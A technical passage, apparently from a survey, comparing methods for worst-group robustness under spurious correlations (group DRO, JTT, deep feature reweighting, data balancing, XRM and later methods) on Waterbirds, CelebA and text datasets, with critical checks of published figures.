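The accuracy holds up until the validation set shrinks to a twentieth, when it drops by more than ten points on Waterbirds. (The caption of the published table places this drop on CelebA, but the numbers show it on Waterbirds.)

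It is surprising that a tenth of the validation set was enough. With only 13 waterbirds on land, a single photograph changes the measured accuracy on this group by almost eight points. If one model is right on 87% of the group and another on 76%, and their mistakes are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so the worse model will often look as good as the better one. But tuning mainly has to avoid bad settings, and a difference of 24 points, as between the two ways of tuning JTT, would show in most samples of 13. Luck may also have played a part, since Liu and colleagues give only one figure for each size. The three identical values for CelebA suggest that the same model was chosen each time.

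The Waterbirds validation set also has unusually many rare examples, because it is balanced across backgrounds. An equally large random sample of the training data would contain about 14 waterbirds on land and 46 landbirds on water, almost the same numbers as a tenth of the validation set. A user with ordinary data would therefore need to label about 1,200 images to get about as many rare examples as Liu and colleagues got from 119. A random sample of 119 training images would contain 1.4 waterbirds on land on average, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none.

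CelebA is the more realistic test because its validation set was not balanced in this way. A twentieth of it is 993 faces, which would include about eight blond men if the proportions match those in the training data. JTT still reached 82.2%. So a very small sample of the worst group can be enough, although a sample of about the same size was not enough on Waterbirds.

### Using the labels for training instead

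Someone who can collect a few hundred group labels could also train on them. Lokhande and colleagues tested this by keeping the group labels of about 10% of the training examples. On Waterbirds this left 508 images with group labels, only five of them in the smallest group. Their method, Worst-off DRO, also uses the examples without group labels. It assigns these to groups so as to maximize the group DRO objective, while keeping the group sizes close to the proportions in the labelled part. The table shows the accuracy on the minority group.

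| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60 | 45 |
| Group DRO on the labelled part only | 44 | 40 |
| Worst-off DRO | 65 | 49 |
| Group DRO with all labels | 83 | 80 |

Group DRO trained on only the labelled data does worse than ERM, unsurprisingly, since it discards about nine tenths of the training data. Worst-off DRO does better than ERM but achieves only a small part of the gain from full labels.

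The reason lies in the objective. With no group labels and exactly known group proportions, the objective is highest when the examples with the largest losses are assigned to the smallest group, and its value is then the CVaR with α equal to that group's share. Worst-off DRO is therefore a version of CVaR DRO in which the group assignments of a few examples are fixed, and fixing five changes little. The method of Hashimoto and colleagues, which uses no group labels, also reached 65% on Waterbirds in this comparison, but only 39% on CelebA.

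Lokhande and colleagues proved that their objective is, with high probability, an upper bound on the true group DRO objective. The proof allows for errors in the estimated group proportions. With K labelled examples and a tolerance of δ, one term in the probability of failure is

$$2e^{-2K\delta^2}$$

For K = 508, this term falls below 5% only if the tolerance δ is at least 0.06, about five times the smallest group's share of 0.012. The bound may still hold, but it barely constrains the size of that group, the one that matters most.

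Compared with the JTT results, these figures suggest that a small number of group labels helps more in tuning than in training. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, while Worst-off DRO reached 65% with 508 labelled training images. The comparison is rough. Lokhande and colleagues also used group labels for model selection, but they first picked the five settings with the highest overall accuracy and then compared minority accuracy among those. The JTT experiments show that prioritizing average accuracy during selection can itself lower worst-group accuracy.

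### Selecting a model without group labels

Several proposals replace worst-group accuracy with a score that needs no group labels. One of them, from *Change is Hard* (2023), is the accuracy on the worst class, which requires only the ordinary labels. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, instead try to reconstruct something like the groups from the trained model. Their method, called EVaLS, works as follows:

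1. Train a network with ERM in the usual way, and split the validation set at random into two parts.
2. From each class in the first part, take the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest. Minority examples are common among the high losses and majority examples among the low ones, so this selection is better balanced than the original data.
3. Retrain only the last layer of the network on the selected examples.
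4. Divide the second part into *environments*, subsets with different mixtures of groups, and choose k and the other settings by the accuracy in the worst environment.

Ghaznavi and colleagues find the environments with an existing technique that uses the ERM model's predictions to divide the examples into two sets, so that the relation between features and labels differs strongly between the sets. Splitting each set by label gives four environments for a problem with two classes.

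The environments don't need to match the groups exactly. Suppose that minority examples make up 40% of a class in environment A and 11% in environment B, and that a model's accuracy within each group is the same in both. Two imaginary models would then score as follows:

| Model | Majority | Minority | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.0 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 91.2 |
| Second | 88.0 | 85.0 | 86.8 | 87.7 |

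If environment B is seven times as large as A, the first model has the higher average accuracy (89.9% compared with 87.6%). The second model has the higher worst-environment accuracy, and it is the right choice for the minority. But the first model's worst-environment score of 81.0% is far above its true minority accuracy of 60%, so the score is useful for comparing models but not for estimating how badly one of them fails. If both environments had the same mixture, the score would be no more informative than the average accuracy on that class.

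The 29-point difference in this example is close to what Ghaznavi and colleagues measured. Across the datasets with spurious correlations, a minority group's share of its class differed between the two environments by 28.7 points on average. They report that a cruder split also works to some extent in several cases. It divides the examples by whether a random linear layer on top of the network's features classifies them correctly.

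The EVaLS paper describes the method's worst-group accuracy as near-optimal on Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars, another image dataset, although EVaLS uses no group labels for training or selection. This claim is limited to those three datasets. For MultiNLI and CivilComments, where the paper sees the main problem as a rare attribute and a rare class, it highlights a version that does use group labels for selection. The inferred environments depend on the ERM model's reliance on a spurious feature, so they should be least informative when a group does badly for some other reason.

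### Proxies, distractors and overlaps

Group labels are useful only if the groups are well chosen, and whoever chooses them may pick the wrong attribute or too many. Sagawa and colleagues tested both problems at once on CelebA. They replaced gender with the related attribute of wearing lipstick, and added four attributes that have no special connection with hair colour: glasses, a smile, a double chin and an oval face. With the label, these five attributes give 2⁶ = 64 groups. They trained group DRO on the 64 groups with a strong ℓ2 penalty and measured accuracy on the original four.

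Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty. The 7.8-point gap between the two group DRO results is about two standard errors, given the 180 blond men in the test set. The experiment does not show whether the proxy or the extra attributes caused this gap. Lipstick is a good proxy because most blond men would be in the groups without lipstick, but those groups would also include blond women who wear none. If these women are easier to classify, a group's average loss understates the loss on the men.

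This comparison is too favourable to group DRO, because ERM's 37.8% was obtained with a penalty that suits group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM more widely and reached 79.7%, slightly more than group DRO with the imperfect groups. A poor choice of groups can therefore cancel group DRO's advantage over well-tuned ERM, even though group DRO still works much better than ERM at the same settings.

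Group labels may also omit some spurious attributes. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset in which each image has an object on top, which determines the label, and a digit or a piece of clothing below. Both the type of the lower picture and its colour are correlated with the label, but only the type has group labels. They report that methods using less group information were better at reducing reliance on the two attributes together. Balancing the known attribute does not penalize a model for using the unknown one.

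Overlapping groups are another difficulty. They are why Liu and colleagues trained group DRO on four simplified CivilComments groups instead of the 16 used for scoring. Creating a separate group for every combination of the eight identities and the label would also remove the overlap, but it would produce 512 groups, many of them tiny or empty.

The simplified groups weaken the guarantee, because a low average loss on a large group doesn't ensure a low loss on each of its parts. The large group's loss is a weighted mean of the losses of its parts, so toxic comments that mention an identity could have an average loss of 0.3 while those that mention Christians have 0.6. Training on fine groups does protect the coarse groups made from them, since if every part has a loss of at most 0.3, so does the whole.

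The choice of groups mattered little on CivilComments. *WILDS* trained group DRO with groups based only on mentions of Black people. Liu and colleagues report that their version had 0.3 points lower worst-group accuracy and 0.5 points higher average accuracy. Both versions separate toxic from non-toxic comments, and balancing those two classes provides most of the benefit.

### Groups that miss the cause

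People often choose groups by looking for a difference in accuracy. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which this misled researchers. A model for diagnosing chest X-rays was more accurate for one sex, but balancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women. Balancing the test data for these objects removed the difference in accuracy between the sexes.

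Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. Each has a label Y, a spurious attribute A and a second attribute S, all with two values. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, Y is fluid around the lungs, A is a pacemaker and S is the patient's sex. The others are versions of CelebA, CivilComments and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A agrees with Y in 95% of the training examples with S = 0 and in 80% of those with S = 1. In the test data, all eight combinations of Y, A and S are equally common. In data with the same skew as the training set, a model that relies on A will do worse on examples with S = 1, although S itself is not the cause.

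They then trained models with group DRO and with resampling, which draws every group equally often, using 15 ways of forming groups. The next table gives results for some of them, averaged over both methods and all four datasets. Accuracy is measured on the two S groups, regardless of the groups used in training.

| Groups used in training | Divergence from test data | Lower accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
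| None (ERM) | 0.527 | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| S | 0.527 | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| S and Y | 0.527 | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| Random | 0.527 | 69.3 | 7.5 |
| A and Y | 0.113 | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| A, S and Y | 0.000 | 79.2 | 2.0 |

The worse S group did best when the training groups combined A, S and Y, and almost as well with groups based on A and Y alone. Groups based on S without A did not help it.

The *divergence* column explains this. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reweighted training data and the test data. If p₁ to p₈ are the shares of the eight combinations after reweighting, then the values in the table correspond to

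$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{1}{8}\ln\frac{1/8}{p_i}$$

The paper prints the divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order, which would give 0.344 for the original data instead of 0.527. Each value of S already makes up half of the training data, and each combination of S and Y makes up a quarter, so resampling these groups equally changes nothing. Even if group DRO put all its weight on S = 1, A would still agree with Y in 80% of cases. Balancing the four combinations of A and Y removes the correlation between A and Y. A smaller imbalance remains because 80% of the examples in which A and Y disagree have S = 1. Including S in the groups removes that imbalance too.

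Across datasets and methods, the correlation between this divergence and test performance ranged in strength from 0.73 to 0.97. But most groupings have a divergence of either 0.527 or about 0.113, so these correlations mainly reflect the difference between groupings that use A and Y together and those that don't. Calculating the divergence also requires the test distribution and every relevant attribute, which a user would rarely know.

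Alloula and colleagues also conclude that using badly chosen groups can be worse than using none, though the evidence is weaker. Groups based on S lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments, which included two further methods that change the network instead of the weights. In the table, ERM and the S groups differ by 1.1 points, with standard deviations of more than 2 points between runs. Resampling with the S groups leaves the training distribution unchanged, so the grouping cannot have made the data worse. The researchers suggest that the methods are slightly inferior to ERM on the same data. Another possible reason is that the researchers tuned the main training settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods.

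Other imperfections in the groups mattered less. Randomly splitting each A-and-Y group in two left the lower accuracy almost unchanged, at 77.8%. Two random halves have about the same average loss, so the maximum group loss, which group DRO minimises, hardly changes. With half of the A-and-Y group labels wrong, the lower accuracy was 74.1%, still above ERM's 70.5%.

JTT uses the groups only to choose the model. The next table shows the *AUC*, the probability that the model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

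| Method and basis for selection | MNIST | CheXpert | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.792 | 0.740 | 0.943 | 0.805 |
| JTT, overall accuracy | 0.925 | 0.734 | 0.948 | 0.786 |
| JTT, groups from S | 0.890 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.786 |
| JTT, groups from A and Y | 0.925 | 0.791 | 0.943 | 0.831 |
| JTT, groups from A, S and Y | 0.922 | 0.682 | 0.943 | 0.831 |

Alloula and colleagues conclude that JTT's success depends on the choice of groups. This is true on CheXpert and CivilComments, where JTT improves on ERM when they select the model by A and Y, but not when they select it by overall accuracy. On MNIST, JTT beats ERM however they select the model, and on CelebA nothing makes a noticeable difference.

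On CheXpert, the groups defined by all three attributes should be ideal for selection, but they give the lowest value in the table, 0.682. This is below ERM and far below the 0.791 from groups based on A and Y. Sampling error is a likely reason. The two rarest of the eight combinations each make up 1.25% of the skewed data, and the whole dataset has 3,225 images, so training and validation together contain at most about 40 images of each. With only a few of these images in the validation set, worst-group accuracy is very noisy, even if the groups are exactly right.

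## Data balancing, last-layer retraining and later methods

Group DRO changes the weights of the groups throughout training, and JTT needs two training runs. Balancing the data once and then training with ERM would be simpler. Idrissi and colleagues compared four ways of balancing the data against Group DRO and JTT. Class balancing uses only the ordinary labels, while group balancing needs a group label for every training example. Each can use either subsampling, which discards examples until every class or group is as small as the smallest, or reweighting, which here means drawing examples so that every class or group comes up equally often.

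They ran the same wide search over settings for every method and chose models by worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Training group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
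| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

JTT clearly beats ERM only on CivilComments, and class reweighting does equally well there. One would expect this if JTT's error set mostly balances the labels on that dataset. On CelebA, class reweighting is 7.3 points ahead of JTT, but JTT's standard deviation across runs was 7.7 points.

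The MultiNLI results suggest how much of the variation in the table is noise. The dataset's three classes are almost equal in size, so class subsampling discards only 309 of the 206,175 sentence pairs, and class reweighting changes almost nothing. ERM and the two kinds of class balancing are therefore nearly the same method here, yet their scores range from 64.9% to 68.0%. A three-point gap elsewhere in the table could also come from the choice of settings.

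By that standard, group balancing matches group DRO on three of the four datasets. Group subsampling has the highest score on Waterbirds, although it trains on only 224 images, 56 from each group. Either the task is very easy for a pretrained network, or the other methods make poor use of the remaining 4,571 images.

On MultiNLI, group DRO leads by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic there, because few pairs contain a negation word and the network has to learn other features anyway. Group DRO can correct such a mild correlation more gently. The amount of discarded data cannot fully explain the gap, since group subsampling keeps 4.4% of the examples on MultiNLI but only 3.4% on CelebA, where it works well.

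They also suggest that class subsampling does badly because it may throw away the worst group. This explanation does not fit Waterbirds, CelebA or CivilComments, where the smallest group belongs to the smallest class, so subsampling keeps all of it. Another possible reason on Waterbirds is that balancing the classes leaves the spurious correlation in place, since about 95% of each type of bird still appears on the matching background.

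### What balancing saves

ERM and the balancing methods have four settings to tune: the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and stopping epoch. Group DRO has five and JTT has six. The median time per epoch was 39 minutes for ERM and group DRO, 74 for JTT and 5 for group subsampling, whose epochs contain far fewer examples.

Group subsampling also depends least on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak weight decay and no early stopping, its mean worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12.0 for group reweighting. This agrees with the theory that discarding examples can change what a large model learns even when reweighting cannot.

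They argue that reweighting resembles subsampling if training stops early, because the model has then seen only some of the majority examples. They put this share at 44% for CelebA after three epochs. But if an epoch draws as many images as the training set contains, the share is 44% after one epoch and about 83% after three, so the resemblance is weaker than they claim.

These methods still need group labels for validation. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO, 19.7 for JTT and 10.4 for group subsampling. That left group DRO at 65.6%, even though it had a group label for every training example. Class reweighting reached 76.2% with group labels only on the validation set, so in these experiments the labels helped more with model selection than with training.

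Balancing may also change the effect of model size. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) studied finetuning pretrained networks with ERM and found striking differences between ways of balancing the classes. Larger models generally did better on the worst group with suitable pretraining and class balancing, although size still did harm in some cases. The earlier finding that wider networks fail more often on blond men therefore does not apply to all large models.

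### Refitting the last layer

Group DRO, JTT and the balancing methods train the whole network, but the gains from retraining only the last layer of group DRO networks suggest that much of the fault lies there. This layer computes a weighted sum of the network's internal features for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which leaves the features alone and replaces the last layer:

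1. Train the network with ERM on the ordinary training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest of the network.
3. From held-out data with group labels, take equal numbers of examples from every group.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples with logistic regression.

For Waterbirds, the held-out data are the validation set. It contains 133 waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset has 532 images. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, far more than the number of images, so Kirichenko and colleagues add an ℓ1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune.

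Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's output for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of one output for the bird and another for the background. Suppose that, for a waterbird on land, the bird adds 1 to the "waterbird" score and the background subtracts 2. The score is then −1, so the network gives the wrong answer even though it has recognised the bird. If refitting the last layer reduces the amount the background subtracts to 0.2, the score becomes 0.8 and the answer is right.

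DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. It used no group labels on the training set, and it was never more than three points below group DRO's published results. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 points on MultiNLI and by about four to five points on the other datasets.

The comparison with JTT is uneven because JTT uses the validation group labels only to choose hyperparameters, while DFR also uses them to retrain the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues think anyone who has these labels should use them for retraining too.

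### Did the network learn the right feature?

These results suggest that a network trained on spurious correlations can still learn the feature that determines the label. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on each of several new versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of matching backgrounds. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

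| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The network in the last row received no images of birds on the wrong background during this training. It misclassifies most of the worst group in ordinary test images, but when the background is removed, it classifies birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data.

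Much of the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds comes from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a new last layer to a ResNet-50 that was pretrained on ImageNet but not trained on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds. With a larger network, ConvNext Large, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. Its pretraining images included many of the Waterbirds species as separate classes. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features.

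Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on artificial images. The top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1, which was the easy, spurious feature. The bottom half showed another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck, which determined the label and was harder to classify. When the spurious digit matched the label in every training image, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. Fitting a new last layer to balanced data still gave high accuracy on the digit and clothing tasks, but not on the car and truck task. When the spurious digit matched the label in only 99% or 95% of the images, refitting the last layer came close to the best possible accuracy on all three tasks. In these experiments, networks failed to learn the right feature only when the spurious correlation was perfect and the right feature was much harder to learn than the spurious one.

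*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for a two-layer convolutional network. It proves that the network quickly learns the spurious feature while its response to the core feature hardly changes from its starting value. This is consistent with the Waterbirds results, because a pretrained network's starting value can already be good enough, as the 88.2% shows. A new last layer can also use information that the original network gave almost no weight. High accuracy after refitting therefore shows that the information is present, but it may not have come from ERM training.

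Pretrained networks usually fail because the last layer weights the features badly, and group DRO seems to help mainly by weighting them better. After Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer on Waterbirds, the ERM network reached 91.1% and the group DRO network about 90%. Across their datasets, no robust training method improved on ERM's features by more than one or two points. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on the satellite images, where the test images were more recent than the training images.

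Weight decay follows a similar pattern. On CelebA, ERM networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before last-layer refitting and the highest afterwards. Strong regularisation may therefore be necessary for training a whole network with group DRO but not for learning good features.

The choice of network matters more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, and found that worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer rose roughly in line with average accuracy before refitting. Someone who plans to refit the last layer can thus choose the network by average accuracy, which requires no group labels. The pattern did not hold for chest X-rays, where refitting often did not help.

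### Retraining on unseen examples

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen developed a similar method at about the same time in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022). They train the network with ERM on one part of the data, then retrain the last layer with group DRO on another part that the network has not seen. Examples that the network has memorised have almost no loss, so retraining on them would change the last layer little. Their features may also differ from those of new examples from the same group.

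One set of experiments kept 30% of the training set for the second step. On Waterbirds, that 30% would contain about 17 waterbirds on land. The table gives worst-group accuracy for several versions of the second step. The version with examples the network had already seen did not use this split.

| Retrained part | Examples | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
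| Last layer | Already seen | Group DRO | 75.2 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Last layer | Unseen | Group DRO | 90.2 | 90.4 | 78.0 | 69.1 |
| Whole network | Unseen | Group DRO | 79.8 | 78.3 | 75.1 | 69.1 |
| Last layer | Unseen | Reweighting | 87.1 | 85.0 | 67.0 | 56.4 |
| Last layer | Unseen | Subsampling | 81.1 | 86.1 | 64.0 | 59.3 |

Using unseen examples raised worst-group accuracy by at least ten points on every dataset except CivilComments. On the first three datasets, retraining the whole network on these examples gave worse results than retraining only the last layer. It also required a search for the right amount of regularisation, while retraining the last layer needed little tuning. Limiting group DRO to a small part of the model is therefore another way to stop it from overfitting.

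Group DRO still helps when it trains only the last layer, beating reweighting and subsampling by 9.8 to 14 points on the text datasets. But DFR reached 74.7% on MultiNLI with balanced logistic regression, so the poor results for simple balancing in this table may be partly due to how Nguyen and colleagues fitted the layer.

With 10% of the training set instead of 30%, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.5% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA. These experiments also used a full validation set with group labels to choose the model, so they used more labels than the percentages suggest. When Nguyen and colleagues used only the validation labels, half for retraining and half for selection, worst-group accuracy was 90.9% on Waterbirds, 88.5% on CelebA, 77.4% on MultiNLI and 70.3% on CivilComments.

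### When the group labels are wrong

Label quality matters more when refitting on a small labelled set. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) showed in theory and in experiments that wrong group labels impair last-layer retraining with either subsampling or upweighting. The paper also introduced RAD, the error-based method that lost accuracy on Waterbirds when the class labels were wrong. RAD needs no group labels for training, and the paper reports that on several datasets it beats methods that rely on group labels when only 5% of those labels are wrong.

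The group sizes in Waterbirds show why so little noise can matter. Suppose 5% of the background labels in the training set are wrong. The group labelled "waterbird on land" then contains about 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, so half of its images have a water background. Similarly, about half of the images labelled "landbird on water" have a land background. After balancing the four labelled groups, about 75% of the birds still appear on the matching background, instead of the 50% that correct labels would give.

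The noise affects the validation set much less, because that set has as many waterbirds on land as on water. With the same 5% noise, about 95% of the examples in each labelled waterbird group would belong there. Held-out data with the same skew as the training data would not have this protection.

### Other ways to infer groups

JTT belongs to a family of methods that look for groups in the behaviour of a trained model. Each relies on a different sign:

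- *Learning from Failure* makes the first of its two networks deliberately biased, and gives more weight to the examples which that network finds hard.
- *EIIL* (environment inference for invariant learning) uses an ERM model's predictions to divide the training data into environments, much as EVaLS divides its validation examples.
- *GEORGE* clusters the examples of each class by their features in a trained network, and then uses the clusters as groups for group DRO.
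- *XRM* (cross-risk minimisation) trains two networks on random halves of the data and uses their mistakes on the half they have not seen.

Clustering can find a group even if the model classifies most of it correctly, which JTT's error set cannot do. But clusters may also reflect differences unrelated to the spurious attribute.

*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) addresses two of JTT's weaknesses. JTT needs group labels for its validation set, and its results depend on when the first model stops training, because it collects that model's errors on its own training examples. XRM trains two networks and holds each training example out from one of them. When a network makes a confident mistake on a held-out example, the other network is trained to make the same mistake, so both come to depend more on the spurious feature. A formula then assigns every training and validation example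 to an environment based on the networks' mistakes.

XRM also chooses its settings by the number of imitated mistakes, so it needs no group labels for validation. The whole procedure takes about as long as one ERM run. Combined with group DRO, it has a published worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 72.2% on CivilComments. All three figures are higher than those Liu and colleagues reported for JTT, which loses most of its advantage on the image datasets when it has no group labels for validation.

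### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

Most of these comparisons use the same few datasets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, training more than 10,000 models. They distinguished several kinds of subpopulation shift and found that existing algorithms improved worst-group accuracy for some kinds but not for others. Doing well on Waterbirds, where the problem is a spurious background, is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on a dataset where one class is rare. They also found that improving worst-group accuracy can worsen other important measures, so which method looks best depends on the measure.

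They call worst-class accuracy, their score for choosing models without group labels, surprisingly effective. On the usual Waterbirds validation set, it exposes the failure of the classifier that uses only the background. Half the birds of each type are on the wrong background in that set, so the classifier's worst-class accuracy is 50%. In a validation set with the training proportions, the same classifier would score 95% on both classes and look excellent. Worst-class accuracy is more dependable when the worst group belongs to a rare class that the model classifies poorly overall, such as toxic comments.

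### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods continue to work on the features themselves. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose SCER in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. SCER uses group labels during training and computes the average features of each group. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on land and on water gives a spurious direction, and the difference between the averages for waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a core direction. SCER adds a term to the worst-group loss that penalises the last layer for using the spurious direction and rewards it for using the core one.

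The term comes from a formula for the worst group's error. In the usual case, where the minority is the worst group, it is

$$\text{worst-group error}=\Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}S-\tfrac{1}{2}C\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. S measures how much the groups differ along the spurious direction and how closely the last layer follows that direction, and C does the same for the core direction. With C = 3 and S = 1, the error is Φ(−1), or about 16%. Reducing S to zero lowers the error to about 7%.

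SCER reached 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. Park and colleagues place it 12.6 points above group DRO on Waterbirds, but they took group DRO's 78.6% from *Change is Hard*. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 91.4% for group DRO, which is 0.2 points above SCER. On CelebA, SCER ties with ElRep, an earlier method that penalises the size of the features in the final layer.

In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine inferred groups with last-layer retraining. After a short ERM run, they measure how much closer each example is to its own class's average than to the other class's average. They split the training data at the median of this margin and train the network to perform similarly on both halves. Finally, they refit the last layer of several saved versions of the network on group-labelled validation data and keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy after refitting.

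On Waterbirds, images with a mismatched background reportedly make up 68% of the low-margin half. This figure appears to come from the balanced test set. It cannot describe the training data, where only 240 of 4,795 images are mismatched, enough to fill at most 10% of one half.

Experiments with variants of the method suggest that the split matters little after refitting. On Waterbirds, four variants had worst-group accuracies between 69.0% and 81.2% before refitting, and between 90.3% and 91.6% afterwards. The best variant used the ordinary loss instead of the new margin. The margin did better in a separate comparison, by 90.3% to 86.8%, but the averages for each class there used group labels from the training data. Refitting is more important, and it worked far better on validation data (92.5%) than on training data (73.8%), partly because the training set has so few waterbirds on land.

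The next table combines published results, mostly from the comparison by Wang and colleagues. "Fitting" means the method trains its last layer on validation examples with group labels. Dashes mark missing entries.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| XRM with group DRO | No | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
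| EIIL | No | Selection | 78.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| JTT | No | Selection | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| Class reweighting | No | Selection | 86.1 | 82.9 | 67.5 |
| DFR | No | Fitting and selection | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Retraining on independent splits | No | Fitting and selection | 90.9 | 88.5 | 70.3 |
| ProME | No | Fitting and selection | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | Selection | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 |
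| Group DRO | Yes | Selection | 91.4 | 88.9 | 69.9 |
| SCER | Yes | – | 91.2 | 91.4 | – |

ProME is barely ahead of DFR on the two image datasets but far ahead on CivilComments. It is unclear why, because in a shorter version of the experiment, changing the first stage made a difference of only 0.3 points on CivilComments after refitting.

### Why results from different papers don't compare

Wang and colleagues warn that the baselines in their comparison come from papers that used different procedures. The ERM and group DRO results on Waterbirds show how much these differences can matter.

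| Experiment | ERM | Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard training | 60.0 | 76.9 | 16.9 |
| Sagawa and colleagues, tuned | 63.7 | 91.4 | 27.7 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | 68.8 | 90.6 | 21.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1 | 78.6 | 9.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6 | 91.4 | 18.8 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.1 | 1.6 |

Group DRO's lead over ERM ranges from less than 2 points to almost 28, even though the methods, dataset and network are nominally the same. Most of the variation comes from ERM, whose worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the learning rate, weight decay and stopping time. Izmailov and colleagues tuned group DRO, but not ERM, for the worst group, while Idrissi and colleagues tuned both equally.

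Copying results from one paper to another can introduce errors. Nguyen and colleagues list JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 88.1%, but Liu and colleagues reported 81.1%, with an average accuracy of 88.0%. With the correct figure, retraining on independent splits beats JTT by 7.4 points instead of 0.4.

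## Group DRO in the training of language models

The classifiers in these comparisons choose among two or three labels, and a large network can fit all of its training examples. A language model instead assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Most sentences could continue in many ways, so even a perfect model would give the actual next token a probability well below 1. Its loss, the negative logarithm of this probability, therefore stays above zero on average in every group. With large classifiers, group DRO's weights stop changing once all the losses reach zero, and language models avoid this problem. But their remaining loss causes another problem, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others.

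The groups also differ. In *pretraining*, when a model learns from a huge collection of text, they are usually *domains*, such as Wikipedia or computer code. In later training, they may be kinds of task or populations of people who judge the model's answers.

### Hard text and badly learned text

Suppose a model trains on news and restaurant reviews, and news is less predictable. The table uses made-up losses per token, which stay constant. The group weights start equal and follow the exponential update for 500 steps with a step size of 0.01.

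| | News | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss any model could reach | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Current loss | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Excess over the lowest loss | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Weight after 500 steps, using the current loss | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Weight after 500 steps, using the excess | 0.08 | 0.92 |

If group DRO uses the current loss, it concentrates on news, where the model can improve by only 0.1. Even a perfect model of news would have a loss of 4.0 there, so the loss on reviews could rise from 3.6 to 4.0 without raising the worst loss. If group DRO uses the excess loss instead, it concentrates on reviews, where the model can improve more.

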